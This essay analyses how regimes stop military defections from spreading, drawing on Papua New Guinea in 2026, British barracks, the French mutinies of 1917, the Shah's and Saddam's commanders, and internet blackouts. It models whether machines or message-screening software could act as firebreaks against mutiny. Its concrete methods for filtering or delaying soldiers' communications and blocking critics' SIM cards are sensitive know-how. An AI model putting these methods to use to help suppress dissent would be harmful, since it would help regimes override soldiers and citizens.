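On the night of 14 April 2026, soldiers blocked roads near Murray Barracks in Port Moresby, Papua New Guinea. The Straits Times' *Papua New Guinea moves to quell soldiers’ protest over alleged corruption* reports that the number of soldiers was small. Local media had accused the defence minister, Billy Joseph, of interfering in army recruitment to enlist men from his home district, and he had already stepped aside. According to PNG Haus Bung's *PM warns soldiers to stop the protest*, four soldiers were about to face a court martial for allegedly leaking footage of over-aged men being enlisted.

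The next morning the chief of the defence force, Rear Admiral Philip Polewara, ordered a month of "close camp" for every unit in the country. The PNG Bulletin's *PNGDF imposes close camp as soldiers mount blockade over recruitment controversy* (2026) lists the terms. Commanders had to limit movement in and out of barracks and keep out civilians who did not live there. Nobody could use a military vehicle without written permission. Armouries got more guards, and units could not issue weapons or ammunition.

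The order cut soldiers off from civilians and made it harder for units to meet, but it left the men inside each barracks together. Shutting the armouries limited what a unit could do if it defected, but did not cut any ties. A machine placed between two units, by contrast, would leave mutineers armed.

The protest hardly spread. NBC News PNG's *Roadblock cleared as soldiers maintain demands over recruitment concerns* (2026) reported that the road was open again by the afternoon of 15 April, although the soldiers had refused to negotiate with a battalion commander and kept to their four demands. Two days later, NBC News PNG's *Claims of Igam soldiers joining recruitment protest remains unverified* (2026) described protest messages in the city of Lae. It was unverified whether soldiers from the city's Igam Barracks had put them up. If they had, they would have been the only group outside Murray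 Barracks to join the protest.

Concessions could explain this as well as confinement. Prime Minister James Marape ordered a halt to the army's internal investigations during the night of the protest. NBC News PNG's *Marape orders halt to internal PNGDF investigation* (2026) appeared at 12:37 a.m., about seven hours before the broadcaster reported the lockdown. According to EMTV's *Directives on Recruitment Issue in Place*, the command then put disciplinary charges on hold, voided the discharges of staff implicated in the affair, cancelled the recruit course and disbanded the recruiting office. On 16 April Marape announced an independent inquiry. The soldiers had won much of what they asked for before the confinement had lasted long enough to wear anyone down.

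The grievance was also narrow, and soldiers elsewhere may have cared little about a recruitment scandal run from headquarters. If so, no cascade would have occurred even without the order.

### Barracks and distance from home

Britain's government started building barracks in English towns in 1792 partly because it feared what soldiers were hearing in pubs. Until then, most troops in England had lodged in inns and alehouses, which by law had to house and feed them at fixed rates. Barracks were unpopular because people associated them with a standing army that a king could use against his subjects.

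Breihan's *Army Barracks in the North East* traces the move to barracks to the French Revolution, which had provoked mutinies in the French royal army. Early in 1792 the Secretary at War sent Colonel Oliver DeLancey incognito through several northern towns to report on the cavalry there. DeLancey found most units sound, but he thought contact with civilians was undermining the loyalty of all of them, and that this was inevitable while they lived in public houses. In July he received orders to buy or build cavalry barracks in six towns, including Birmingham, Manchester and Sheffield. Over the next two decades the government built, bought or rented more than 200 barracks.

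Britain's army did not go over to a revolution, but barracks had little to do with that. DeLancey had judged most of the cavalry loyal before the first barracks opened. The government also had other reasons for the wider building programme. Innkeepers complained that billeting was ruining them, and magistrates wanted cavalry close by during strikes. After 1793 the government had to house a large army near the coast in case the French invaded. Kent, the part of England nearest to France, received 22 of the 146 barracks sites chosen during the 1790s, according to Canterbury Archaeology's *Canterbury Barracks* (2022). A government concerned only with separating soldiers from radical workers would have had little reason to favour Kent.

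The separation was also incomplete. According to Breihan's figures for October 1796, only about half of the garrison in the eastern part of the Northern District lived in the new barracks, and the rest were still in billets. Comparing the conduct of the two halves would give better evidence of the effect of barracks than the loyalty of the army as a whole does, provided that the army had not put its least trusted regiments mainly in one type of housing.

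Posting men away from home was a separate measure. Breihan notes that the militia, which counties raised by ballot, rarely served in or near their own counties once called up. The Durham and Northumberland regiments spent most of the years after 1792 on the Yorkshire coast and then moved further south. These men would have found it easier to face a hungry crowd that did not include their relatives, although the army also had to station regiments where it expected the French to land.

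France tried a much shorter distance in June 1907, during mass protests by winegrowers in Languedoc. Many conscripts of the 17th Infantry Regiment came from the area around Béziers, where they were stationed, so the army moved the regiment to Agde, some twenty kilometres away. When the soldiers heard that troops had killed protesters in Narbonne, about 500 of them marched back to Béziers with their weapons. They gave up after negotiations, and the government sent them to Gafsa, in Tunisia, where they caused no further trouble. But before the end of the month, parliament had also passed a law against the adulterated wine that the protests were about.

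The move to Agde failed as a firebreak because it ended the soldiers' daily contact with the town without weakening their attachment to it, and news of the deaths could still reach them. Tunisia was far enough away to stop them from marching home, whatever they felt.

Critics in Britain thought that separating soldiers from civilians was itself dangerous. In a debate of 13 July 1820 about new barracks for the Life Guards in London, recorded in Hansard's *Commons Chamber*, one member argued that barracks would destroy the connection between citizen and soldier and give the army a "corporate spirit". He compared such an army to the Praetorian guards of Rome and the janissaries of the Ottoman Empire, who sometimes served despots and sometimes dethroned them. The House approved the barracks by 98 votes to 40. He was more worried about coups than mutinies, but his reasoning applies to both, because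 soldiers who know only one another have fewer people outside the army to restrain them.

### The French mutinies of 1917

The French army used several of these measures at once in 1917. Loez's *Improviser l'indiscipline* describes a wave of mutinies that began on 29 April, shortly after a failed offensive. Incidents occurred almost daily from mid-May to mid-June, and the last came in early September. Tens of thousands of soldiers took part, but regiment by regiment or division by division, without a common plan. Most episodes lasted a few hours, until commanders transported, arrested or dispersed the mutineers.

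The mutinies show contact between neighbouring units more clearly than most cases do. Men of the 21st Infantry Regiment heard, probably from gunners camped nearby, that three other regiments had rebelled. At a disorderly meeting afterwards, some said they would refuse to go to the trenches only if the others did. One soldier admitted saying he would not march if nobody else did. The colonel of the 370th Regiment blamed his men's mood on a regiment in the next billet and two others that had passed through. Loez's table of the mutinies includes ten men of the 224th who tried to join the 17th to avoid going to the front.

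Commanders tried to cut these ties with roadblocks and frequent roll-calls. Mutineers got round them by walking from camp to camp and arranging to meet halfway between units. The army largely kept the mutinies divided into small local protests, but new regiments went on mutinying for weeks. This only partly fits the distinction between news and action. Blocking the roads made it hard for regiments to act together, but a regiment that had only heard of other mutinies could still start its own. This suggests that many soldiers needed little outside reassurance once they had enough from their own comrades.

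Sending men on leave broke up the groups of friends on which each mutiny depended. The authorities knew this, and tolerated great disorder on trains and in stations to achieve it. But leave was also one of the mutineers' main demands, so granting it removed a grievance as well as separating the men. Men returning from leave spread news too. One soldier wrote that men back from a day's leave had reported that the revolution had begun and that shops in Paris were burning, including the department store La Samaritaine. He wrote that everyone was singing with hope.

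The command also separated soldiers without moving them. General Philippe Pétain, who took over during the mutinies, telegraphed on 8 June that a collective act can always be turned into an individual one. An officer only had to give the order to a few men, he said, starting with the troublemakers, and arrest those who refused.

Loez describes a small case in which about fifty gunners of the 46th Artillery Regiment refused to go back to the line without the rest a general had promised them. Officers and sergeants talked to them, threatened to report names and asked those willing to go to step aside. One gunner saw three others go to put on their equipment, so he did the same. Others had been telling one another they would go if the rest went. After about an hour and a half, they had all boarded the lorries. A court later sentenced one of them to death, but he was not executed.

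That was a cascade in the other direction, with each man's obedience leading others to obey. The model of a line of units leaves this out because defection in it is permanent. If a few obedient comrades can bring mutineers back, a member who never refuses might do more than stop defection from spreading, at least while soldiers can still reverse their refusal. But the gunners could see and hear the men they followed, and those men had taken part in the refusal themselves.

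Loez's evidence cannot show how much of the army's recovery came from separation. About thirty men were executed after the mutinies, and the general responsible for the failed offensive had lost his command in mid-May. By the summer, soldiers who wanted rest, leave and an end to useless attacks had fewer reasons to mutiny, even in regiments that had not been isolated.

### How isolation can backfire

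Confinement keeps aggrieved people together. Loez finds that the mutinies of 1917 began mostly in the camps, villages and huts where soldiers stayed between spells in the trenches. In the trenches, protest was almost impossible because the enemy was so near. Away from the front, men discussed refusing over their shared meals, and one morning, when no officers or sergeants were around, men in one regiment made a red flag from a strip of belt and a stick. In the longest mutiny, the 217th Infantry Regiment dug in at a camp for more than ten days, kept strict discipline and elected delegates.

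Whether confinement makes a soldier more likely to defect depends partly on what his outside contacts want. Suppose he has ten comrades and ten outside contacts, and will refuse orders once a quarter of the people he is in touch with favour refusal. If three comrades refuse and everyone outside disapproves, only 15 per cent favour refusal, so he obeys. If he is confined to barracks and loses touch with the outside, the share rises to 30 per cent and he refuses too. But if only two comrades refuse and five of his outside contacts side with the protesters, confinement lowers the share from 35 per cent to 20 per cent and he stays loyal.

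French families in 1917 often did not encourage soldiers to revolt, although DeLancey assumed that civilians always did. Loez quotes a letter telling a soldier not to side with the men in revolt because some of them might be shot. Confining soldiers probably removes more encouragement to defect during a popular uprising than during a quarrel inside the army, such as the one in Papua New Guinea.

Splitting up a suspect unit has a different drawback, which is that it can connect distant units. The 20 soldiers of a unit in the line all know one another, which makes 190 ties. If the army sends ten of them to each of two distant units, 100 of those ties run between the two, compared with four in the usual bridge between neighbours in the line. If one of the host units later defects and the friends have kept in touch, each of the ten men in the other sees ten defectors and defects too, and his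 new unit follows him. A machine at the front of either unit would not block these ties.

Posting the 20 men to 20 different units is much safer, since any two of those units then share only one tie. But if the men stay openly disobedient, each becomes the first example his new comrades see. If those comrades all need two examples before they disobey, they would ignore him. If one soldier in twenty needs only one example, about 13 of the 20 host units would contain such a soldier and fall, and without firebreaks the rest of the line would fall after them. Breaking up a mutinous unit can therefore spread the mutiny, which is presumably one reason armies also imprison the men or post them far away.

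### The cost in battle

Isolated units also fight badly. *Endgames*, Bou Nassif's study of Arab militaries and the uprisings of 2011, explains why autocrats often accept this. Armies perform well when field officers have authority to act, units trust one another enough to operate together and merit decides promotion, but all of these can also help officers organise a coup. Bou Nassif recommends Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) as the fullest account of this trade-off. It argues that rulers who fear coups restrict training, centralise command and limit communication between units. Talmadge explains that they keep these restrictions in force all the time because a coup is quick and can give everything to whoever moves first, so the ruler has to prevent it in advance.

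Bou Nassif cites Saddam Hussein as an example of a ruler who changed course. A series of defeats early in the Iran-Iraq War (1980–1988) forced Saddam to reverse the most damaging of his precautions. The Iraqi army performed better after 1986 and nearly broke the Iranian forces in 1988. But by then Iran was exhausted, and Iraq was using chemical weapons on a large scale and had received a lot of foreign equipment, so the timing alone does not show how much the change of policy contributed. The army did not overthrow Saddam after he relaxed these precautions, which suggests that some of them had harmed him more than they protected him.

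Bou Nassif regards such reversals as exceptions. Egypt's Gamal Abdel Nasser lost wars to Israel in 1956 and 1967 and was still in power when he died in 1970. A ruler can survive a defeat abroad more easily than a coup. Isolation may be a bigger problem during an uprising, because a unit confined to barracks without vehicles or ammunition cannot clear a square, and a government facing crowds in ten cities could not confine its whole army for a month and still use it. Papua New Guinea could manage a month of confinement in peacetime. *U.S., Papua New Guinea engineers prepare Igam Barracks classrooms for renovation* (DVIDS, 2026) reports that by July its engineers were renovating classrooms at Igam Barracks with American troops.

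Unlike roadblocks and locked gates, an automated firebreak might avoid this drawback, because two units could share supplies and orders through machines while few of their soldiers had any reason to meet. But units learn to fight together by training together, and soldiers who train together make friends. A force that kept its units effective this way would keep creating unrecorded friendships through which defection can spread past a machine.

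### Divided forces and defection

Statistical studies cover many more countries than these cases do, but they measure how governments divide their forces, not how they confine them. Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, finds that security forces are more likely to defect under rulers who have taken a broad set of measures to prevent coups, known as coup-proofing. She suggests that this helps explain why regimes that look extremely stable can collapse quickly during nonviolent uprisings.

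Dworschak describes how counterbalancing might have this effect. According to earlier work by Dahl and by Philipp Lutscher, rival bodies with separate commands leave soldiers frustrated, harder to supervise and less effective. Bou Nassif adds that officers tend to unite in dislike of the police or paramilitary force set up to balance them. But the disloyalty may come first, because rulers with disloyal officers have the strongest reason to create a rival force.

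Dworschak argues that the reason a state divides its forces matters more than the division itself. Many states have several parallel forces because each specialises in a task, such as counterinsurgency or conventional war. He expects this "differentiation" to reduce defection, since specialised soldiers are better equipped, have fewer grievances and are more confident that the government will win. His statistical model of violent and nonviolent uprisings in many countries supports this. According to Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?*, moving from minimal to moderate differentiation lowers an average country's predicted likelihood of defection in a given year of an uprising from 76 per cent to 14 per cent.

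A change that large should be treated with some caution. The relationship was clearest in countries with a low risk of coups, where Dworschak expects division to be purely for specialisation. These countries may also have better-paid soldiers and more popular governments. A statistical model can adjust for some of these differences, but not for loyalty that nobody has measured. Researchers also can't always tell why a government created a force. A regime may describe its presidential guard as a specialist unit when the guard's real job is to watch the army.

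These figures show that dividing a force can make a first defection more likely. The greater difficulty in applying them to firebreaks is that they give little evidence of how far a defection then spreads, which is what a firebreak is meant to affect. Dworschak's measure records a defection whenever some segment of the security forces openly changes sides during a year of the uprising, so one company that nobody follows counts the same as the collapse of an army. A divided force might have more defections that stay small, and the measure would make it look worse than a united force that seldom defects but then defects entirely.

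The 2011 uprisings allow a rough comparison. In Libya and Yemen, some units defected as a body while others stayed loyal and fought for the regime. In Egypt and Tunisia the military as a whole held back from violence, and in Syria and Bahrain it attacked the protesters. Syria's army did not splinter, but isolation may not be the reason. Bou Nassif explains this kind of loyalty mainly by identity. Officers who come from the ruler's own group and fear the groups protesting are likely to defend him whatever their rank. Syrian soldiers were also far from tightly confined, since the deserters' accounts show that they could buy leave from their officers.

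### Machines as one more separate body

If a government put its machines into a new force with its own command, it would be dividing its forces again, and soldiers could interpret this in either of the two ways Dworschak describes. Machines that cleared mines or drove supply lorries through ambushes would make soldiers safer and victory more likely, which should make soldiers less inclined to defect. If the machines guarded the barracks, soldiers would more likely see them as a rival force created because the government did not trust its soldiers.

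Resentment of that sort could cancel the benefit of good placement. A unit in the line with one machine at its front still falls if any of the 18 soldiers behind it would refuse after seeing a single refusal. If the machines' arrival raised the share of such soldiers from one in a hundred to one in twenty, that risk would rise from about 17 per cent to about 60 per cent. More soldiers might also refuse without any example, which a firebreak cannot prevent.

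The figures of 76 and 14 per cent do not apply directly to machines. Part of the effect Dworschak describes comes from the men in the specialised forces, who are better trained and more satisfied, and machines have no grievances to reduce. A machine also cannot change sides out of sympathy, as members of a rival human force can, although it may end up obeying whoever takes over its command. Only the effect on the remaining soldiers would carry over, and their number shrinks as automation proceeds.

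The evidence applies even less closely to a machine that takes over one clerk's or sentry's post in an existing unit. The machine has no separate command, budget or promotions for soldiers to envy, so its arrival is more like an unpopular transfer than the creation of a rival army. But after a mutiny, soldiers might well suspect that a machine in the signals office is there to guard against them, whatever they are told.

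## What happened when regimes controlled soldiers' communications

A regime can also leave soldiers where they are and control the messages that reach them. Rulers have barred officers of equal rank from dealing directly with one another, restricted soldiers' phones, news and meetings with outsiders, and cut communications for a whole country, soldiers included. These measures are closer to what an automated relay would do than locked barracks are, because they stop messages without moving anyone.

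### Banning contact between equals

Suppose ten commanders are all in contact with one another and with the ruler, which makes 55 ties. If the ruler then forbids them to deal with one another and has each report only to him, ten ties remain, forming a star with the ruler at the centre.

Suppose also that each commander defects once two of his contacts have. Before the ban, two defections cause the other eight commanders to defect. After the ban, the same two defections cause no others, because each commander's only contact is the ruler, who never defects. The ruler is then an immune node on every path between commanders.

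| Arrangement | Ties | Commanders who follow the first two defectors | Most commanders who can plan together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in contact | 55 | 8 | 10 |
| Star | 10 | 0 | 10, but only through the ruler |
| Everyone in contact, ruler cut off | 45 | 8 | 10 |
| Star, ruler cut off | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In a star network, commanders can communicate only with the ruler, so each is isolated if they lose contact with him. The ban on communicating with one another also prevents loyal commanders from reassuring each other. A commander who would fight for the ruler if two others did cannot find out whether they will.

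Some commanders may stay in touch secretly. Suppose two of ten commanders defect, and each forbidden tie has a one in five chance of surviving, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the other eight is still in touch with at least one defector is about 97 per cent, but the chance that at least one is in touch with both is about 28 per cent. News of the defections will almost certainly get out, but a commander who would defect only after two others had will probably not hear of both. A secret friendship matters more if commanders respond to the share of their contacts who have defected. A single defector is one of a commander's ten contacts before the ban, but a secret friend who defects after it is one of only two, the other being the ruler.

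### The Shah's service chiefs

Iran's armed forces were organised much like this under Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi. According to Eisenstadt (2011), in *Iran's Islamic Revolution*, the heads of the army, navy and air force reported directly to the Shah, who forbade them to meet to plan or coordinate. He also had to approve every troop movement and military flight. Roberts (1996), in *Khomeini's Incorporation of the Iranian Military*, adds that the Shah placed officers who were personal enemies of each other alternately in the chain of command.

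No service chief overthrew the Shah during the year of protests that ended his rule, but the chiefs could not defend his regime either. In January 1979, the American general Robert Huyser urged them to start conferring with one another and drawing up plans. Roberts reports that the chief of staff, General Abbas Gharabaghi, asked the Americans to do the planning for him and said he could not hold the military together if the Shah left. Huyser told Washington that the chiefs were unwilling or unable to plan for any situation. The Shah left on 16 January. On 11 February, the Supreme Council of the Armed Forces did make a joint decision to declare the military neutral and order everyone back to base.

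The ban was only part of the reason. Roberts points out that a section of any one service could have put down unarmed crowds without help from the others, and he gives equal weight to the lack of decisive leadership and the officers' psychological dependence on the Shah. Eisenstadt writes that the Shah sent out troops who were not trained or equipped for crowd control, then restricted what they could do. The Shah might have wavered just as much if his chiefs had met regularly.

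Much of the defection also began far below the chiefs, among conscripts, junior officers and air force technicians. On 11 December 1978, conscripts at the Lavisan Barracks in Tehran killed more than a dozen officers, and Eisenstadt says this inspired mutinies elsewhere. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the exiled leader of the opposition, repeatedly called on soldiers to desert, and demonstrators gave deserters civilian clothes and the fare home. A ban on contact among three or four senior men did not stop any of this. Roberts thinks the Shah's policy of keeping the services apart even made younger soldiers more receptive to the broadcasts. But they had other reasons to listen, since conscripts earned very little and came from the same parts of society as the demonstrators.

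### Saddam Hussein's commanders

Under Saddam Hussein, Iraqi commanders needed explicit permission to deal with neighbouring units outside their own chain of command, even in combat, according to Stephen Hosmer's RAND study *Why the Iraqi Resistance to the Coalition Invasion Was So Weak* (2007). The study draws mainly on interviews with senior Iraqi officers and officials after the American-led invasion of 2003. Six rival bodies, from the regular army to party militias, each had a separate chain of command that ended with Saddam.

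He also made the remaining ties dangerous to use. Security officers bugged commanders' phones, offices, homes and cars, and the security services set up fake coup groups to trap the disloyal. An officer who heard a colleague complain about the regime had reason to suspect a test. This suspicion may do more to stop a conspiracy than the ban itself, since secret ties are of little use to officers who cannot trust each other.

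Saddam, at the centre of this network, was hard to reach. He said he had used a telephone only twice since 1990, for fear of American air strikes, and one of his vice-presidents said it sometimes took three days to contact him. During the invasion, a wing commander at an air base in Baghdad waited for orders that never came. A corps commander gave a demolition unit written orders to blow up a bridge over the Euphrates when the Americans got close, but the officer there waited for permission from Baghdad, which did not arrive in time. Reports sent to the leadership could also be false. The commander of one Republican Guard division said he continually reported invented victories to Saddam's son Qusay, because any commander who told the truth would lose his head.

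No coup removed Saddam, but his army dissolved in less than three weeks. The Al-Nida Armoured Division had shrunk from about 13,000 soldiers to fewer than 1,000 by the time American forces closed in on Baghdad, although it had never fought them on the ground. About thirty prisoners, most of them ordinary soldiers, told interviewers that small groups had decided to surrender without any order from above. Officers allowed this by deserting or by ignoring it.

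Soldiers could reach these decisions without messages from other units. A captain defending Kirkuk left after asking his commander why he should stay when the people behind him were retreating. According to RAND, some soldiers judged American intentions by what the bombers hit. They doubted that the Americans meant to remove Saddam while his palaces were still standing, and became more convinced when bombs struck party headquarters. Rules about contact between commanders could not block this information.

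Saddam designed the ban to prevent coups, and it may have helped. The desertions were therefore not simply a failure of the ban. Most of these soldiers were facing a far stronger army, and RAND gives fear of air attack as a major reason for desertion. The Iraqi case shows that soldiers can desert in large numbers while their commanders are almost completely cut off from one another, but not how many would have deserted if they had faced only their own citizens.

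### Phones, news and outside meetings

Other rules limited soldiers' contact with people outside the force. On 10 August 2016 the Maldives National Defence Force barred soldiers from meeting ministers, members of parliament, candidates, party activists, diplomats or any other foreigners without permission from a senior military official. *Maldives army bars soldiers from meeting politicians and foreigners* (Maldives Independent, 2016) reports that officers also could not attend social gatherings where politicians or foreigners were present.

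President Abdulla Yameen faced a coalition that had vowed to arrest him, and he was also fighting his half-brother, a former president, for control of the ruling party. The party fight may be why the order covered ministers as well as opponents. An opposition needs armed men to arrest a president, and soldiers who never speak to its leaders cannot easily judge whether it will win or protect them afterwards. The order made it harder for outsiders to start a defection, but soldiers could still talk to one another, so a defection could spread inside the force as easily as before.

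The order may also have had the unwanted effect of publicly signaling that the leadership doubted its soldiers' loyalty. No study appears to have examined whether the order changed how soldiers behaved. The government had also purged the security forces several times before 2016, which would make it difficult to isolate the effect of one more rule.

Restrictions on phones are harder still to interpret, because armies have good military reasons for them. In July 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, some American troops in Jordan heard that they would have to give up their phones. The American commander for the region was concerned that Iran could learn whether its missiles had hit their targets from videos that soldiers posted online, according to a Reuters report in Mint's *Iran war*. Such a ban cuts soldiers off from their families and other units just as one meant to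 prevent mutiny would, so a phone ban by itself is poor evidence that a government fears defection.

### Blackouts that reach everyone

On 28 January 2011, during the uprising against President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's government cut off the internet and mobile phones across the country. *Unplugging a Nation* describes the shutdown as an effort to "quarantine dissent". The political scientist Navid Hassanpour argued in a 2011 conference paper, *Media Disruption Exacerbates Revolutionary Unrest*, that it spread dissent instead. He treated the shutdown as a natural experiment, an event that researchers did not arrange but that changes one condition sharply enough for them to compare what happened before and after.

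According to Hassanpour, quoted by CBS News, the cut drew in people who had taken no interest in the protests and forced people to communicate face to face. They left home to check on relatives and find out what was happening, and protests broke out all over Cairo and in the rest of the country. Gerbaudo similarly argues in *The 'Kill Switch' as 'Suicide Switch'* (2013) that online communication had worked alongside conversation in the street and had not replaced it.

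Hassanpour's paper also contains a threshold model in the tradition of Granovetter, as Slee (2011) explains in a sceptical commentary. If people respond to the share of their contacts who are protesting, a blackout can make them more or less likely to join, as confinement to barracks can with soldiers. Someone becomes more likely to join if their neighbours are protesting and the friends they talk to by phone are not, and less likely if the reverse is true. The blackout therefore helps protests start where one or two active people already live, but makes it harder to draw people from quiet streets.

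The Egyptian evidence is seriously weakened because the government chose when to cut the network. It presumably did so because it expected large protests, and 28 January was a Friday, when midday prayers bring crowds together anyway. The protests might have grown just as much with the phones working. One abrupt cut in one country also cannot show whether protests grew because people lost information or because they were angry at losing it. The cut may even have signalled to the public that the government was frightened.

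An outage that nobody planned would avoid part of this problem. Hassanpour (2017), in *Civil War and Contagion in Small Worlds*, looks at the Syrian outage of 2012, the only one in the war to cut off the whole country for several days. Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor, said an intelligence officer had told him that National Security Agency hackers caused it by accident when they disabled a major router while trying to install spying software on it. Hassanpour argues that, if this is true, the outage amounts to an experiment on how communications technology affects urban conflict, because its timing did not depend on how the fighting was going.

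The argument rests on a second-hand account from Snowden. Hassanpour supports it with an email in which a company that monitored the Syrian internet reported that the routers had stopped working while the physical network remained intact. This fits Snowden's account, but the same pattern might appear if the government had switched off its own routers. Even if the outage was an accident, it happened during a civil war between armed groups that had been fighting for months, so it may reveal little about how garrisons decide whether to obey.

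In Iran, protests shrank during a blackout, contrary to the idea that blackouts make unrest worse. The authorities blocked the internet and telephone lines almost completely from 8 January 2026, the day nationwide protests peaked. The British government's *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026* states that the security forces used firearms and suppressed the protests, and that far fewer people took part between 11 and 13 January. Activists had counted at least 646 dead by the time Iranians could call abroad again, according to Michigan Public's *People in Iran describe heavy security and some damage in first calls* (2026). Killing on that scale could have emptied the streets with or without a blackout, so the effect of the blackout is as uncertain in Iran as it is in Egypt.

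Hassanpour studied civilians, so applying his argument to soldiers requires a further inference. If a blackout spreads protests across more towns, more garrisons face crowds at the same time, and each has its own reason to refuse orders even if it hears nothing from the others. But a soldier who refuses during a blackout may never learn that another garrison has also refused. It is unclear whether Iranian soldiers still had working phones in January or whether any units refused orders during those days.

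Later reports of disobedience in Iran concern pay. Iran International reported in March, in *Pay delays hit Iran security units as morale declines* (2026), that some personnel had refused to attend pro-government gatherings after the Special Units Command paid wages late for the third time that year. The broadcaster is critical of the government and relied on unnamed sources. If the report is right, the late wages gave many units the same grievance at once, and blocking messages between them would not have removed it.

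### When software carries the messages

There is no documented case of software deciding which of soldiers' messages to one another get through, so its effect on defection can only be inferred. The clearest change would be that fewer people know about a communications cut beforehand. If 30 operators, engineers and clerks have to know, and each has a 2 per cent chance of warning someone, the chance of at least one warning is about 45 per cent. If software does most of the work and only three people know, the chance falls to about 6 per cent.

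Automation would also reduce the number of people who must agree to cut soldiers' communications. Signals staff are members of the force, and an operator who keeps a line open against orders has already defected. Software removes many of these opportunities to refuse but makes the remaining ones more important. In a staff of 30, the others can often do the work of one person who refuses, but if only one person can change the network's settings, that person's refusal may be enough to prevent the cut.

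Software could be more selective than a blackout, and Iran already has some of the means. Michigan Public reported that in January 2026 people in Tehran could call abroad but could not receive calls back from journalists in Dubai, and could open government-approved local websites but no foreign ones. The Iranian authorities have also disabled the SIM cards of individual critics, as Fakti's *SIM card blocking* describes, and some people regained access only after deleting posts or promising to stop protesting. These were civilians, but a regime could treat suspect soldiers the same way. That might give soldiers another reason to leave, because Iranians need their phone numbers for banking and a blocked soldier could lose access to his wages.

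A selective relay would also have to distinguish ordinary military coordination from coup plotting. Two officers who arrange to move their tanks towards the capital on the same night may intend to defend it or to seize it, and their messages could be identical. Blocking such messages would keep the army from fighting well, but allowing them would also allow the coordination that the regime fears.

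Delaying news of a mutiny could sometimes be enough to keep other units from joining it. Most of the French mutinies of 1917 lasted only a few hours, and a relay that held back news of such a mutiny until the next day would deliver it after the mutiny was over. The news might still encourage other units. Delay would do much less against desertion, because deserters would still be gone when the news arrived.

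If every message between units passed through one relay, the regime would not need to know who was friends with whom. In the line of units, stopping news takes two machines at one end of a unit, and an unrecorded friendship can defeat them. A single relay closes all the official channels at once, so friendships matter only if the friends can meet or talk some other way. This is the star again, with software at the centre, and it has the same weakness. Anyone who captures the relay can cut off the ruler or send orders in his name to the whole force, which makes it at least as attractive a target as the radio station in an old-fashioned coup.

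Soldiers would probably learn that software was screening their messages. A soldier who hears nothing alarming from the next garrison can normally assume that it is still obeying orders, but not if he knows that a relay would have held back any bad news. He may then find a rumour that reaches him some other way more convincing than he would if messages were not screened.

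## Whether soldiers would treat machines as comrades, and whether machines would hold

A relay that screens messages works even if soldiers see it as equipment. But for a machine that takes a soldier's place in a unit to act as a firebreak, the soldiers around it may have to treat its obedience as an example, and it must keep obeying whatever happens near it. Nobody appears to have tested either condition in an army. The nearest evidence comes from network models, online games in which people played alongside bots (programs that act on their own), and experiments with language models.

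### Immune contacts who count

*Kinetics of social contagion* (Ruan, Iñiguez and colleagues, 2015) uses a threshold model, in which people adopt a behaviour once a large enough share of their contacts have. It adds randomly chosen immune people, called blocked nodes, who never adopt the behaviour. They "do count when their neighbors consider the decision to adopt", so each one makes it harder for their neighbours to reach their thresholds.

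Suppose that ties form at random, that people have *z* contacts on average, that everyone has the same threshold *φ*, and that a share *r* of people are immune. A single adopter can then start a cascade through a large part of the network only if

(1 − *r*) × *e*^(−*z*) × Σ *z*^*k* / (*k* − 2)! > *z*,

where the sum runs over whole numbers *k* from 2 up to 1/*φ*. The sum covers people with so few contacts that one adopter is enough to move them. A large cascade needs enough of these people to form a connected chain across the network, and immune nodes break the chain.

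In a force where soldiers have four contacts on average and defect once 20 per cent of those contacts have, about 42 per cent of members would have to be immune to rule out a large cascade. That figure assumes soldiers count their immune contacts. If the immune members are machines and soldiers ignore them, the formula gives about 74 per cent.

Machines that soldiers ignore can even make a force less stable. If soldiers have seven contacts on average, one defector cannot start a large cascade of defections, because for most soldiers he is less than a fifth of their contacts. Replacing soldiers at random with ignored machines leaves the rest with fewer human contacts, so each defector is a larger share of them. Once machines make up more than about 18 per cent of the force, a single defector can start a large cascade.

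Ruan and colleagues also let people in their model adopt at a small, steady rate without any example. Everyone who is not immune then adopts eventually, and immune people only slow the process. In a network with seven contacts per person and a threshold of 20 per cent, the spread changed from fast to slow when about 70 per cent of people were immune. That is far more than defenders of placement have in mind, but the immune people were placed at random, so the result does not show what a few well-placed ones could do.

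The immune people in this model stand for people who reject a new technology because they prefer a rival product, dislike the company or object on principle. Others can learn something from such a refusal because the person could have chosen differently, whereas a machine that keeps obeying has made no such choice.

### When soldiers ignore the machine

Suppose a soldier has four contacts and will defect once 30 per cent of them have. One contact defects, which makes 25 per cent, so he stays. Now suppose a machine had replaced one of the three loyal contacts. If the soldier counts the machine, the share is still 25 per cent. If he ignores it, he has in effect lost a loyal contact, so one in three has defected, or 33 per cent, and he defects too.

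A machine can keep a soldier loyal even if he doesn't regard it as a full comrade. If it counts for a fraction *w* of a person, the share of defectors is 1/(3 + *w*), which stays below 30 per cent as long as *w* is more than a third.

The machine might also have replaced the contact who defected, and would then have helped even if the soldier ignored it. A commander cannot know in advance which contact will defect, so the fair comparison is between probabilities. The table is based on the assumption that each human contact defects independently.

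| The soldier's four contacts | Chance he defects if each person has a 10 per cent chance of defecting | Chance he defects if each person has a 30 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Four people | 5 per cent | 35 per cent |
| Three people and a machine he counts | 3 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Three people and a machine he ignores | 27 per cent | 66 per cent |

A machine that the soldier counts among his contacts makes him slightly less likely to defect, while one he ignores makes him much more likely to. The difference is this large only because he has so few contacts. With ten contacts and the same threshold, he defects once three of them have. Replacing up to three of his loyal contacts with machines he ignores doesn't change that number, but replacing a fourth reduces it to two.

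Whether soldiers treat machines as comrades hardly matters in the line of units. If soldiers there defect once two of their contacts have, whatever share that is, the machine at position 1 works by removing someone who would have defected, regardless of what soldiers think of it. If they respond to the share of contacts who defect, the machine is a reliable contact under Morris's condition only if soldiers treat it as one. But each soldier has about twenty contacts, so ignoring one changes little. The lowest threshold at which a single machine can save the rest of the unit rises from about 5.3 to 5.6 per cent. Ignoring the machine would matter more if, as interviews with Syrian deserters suggest, soldiers listen mainly to a few people they trust.

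A machine's influence on a soldier deciding whether to obey probably also depends on why he is watching others. If he wants to know whether refusing is right, he can learn nothing from a machine's obedience, because the machine could not have objected. If he is afraid of arrest, a machine that can raise the alarm matters to him even if he has little respect for it. If he is trying to guess who will win, he may count it, like a tank, as part of the strength of the side that controls it. A machine could therefore deter a frightened soldier without influencing one who thinks the order is wrong.

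### How people respond to bots in their networks

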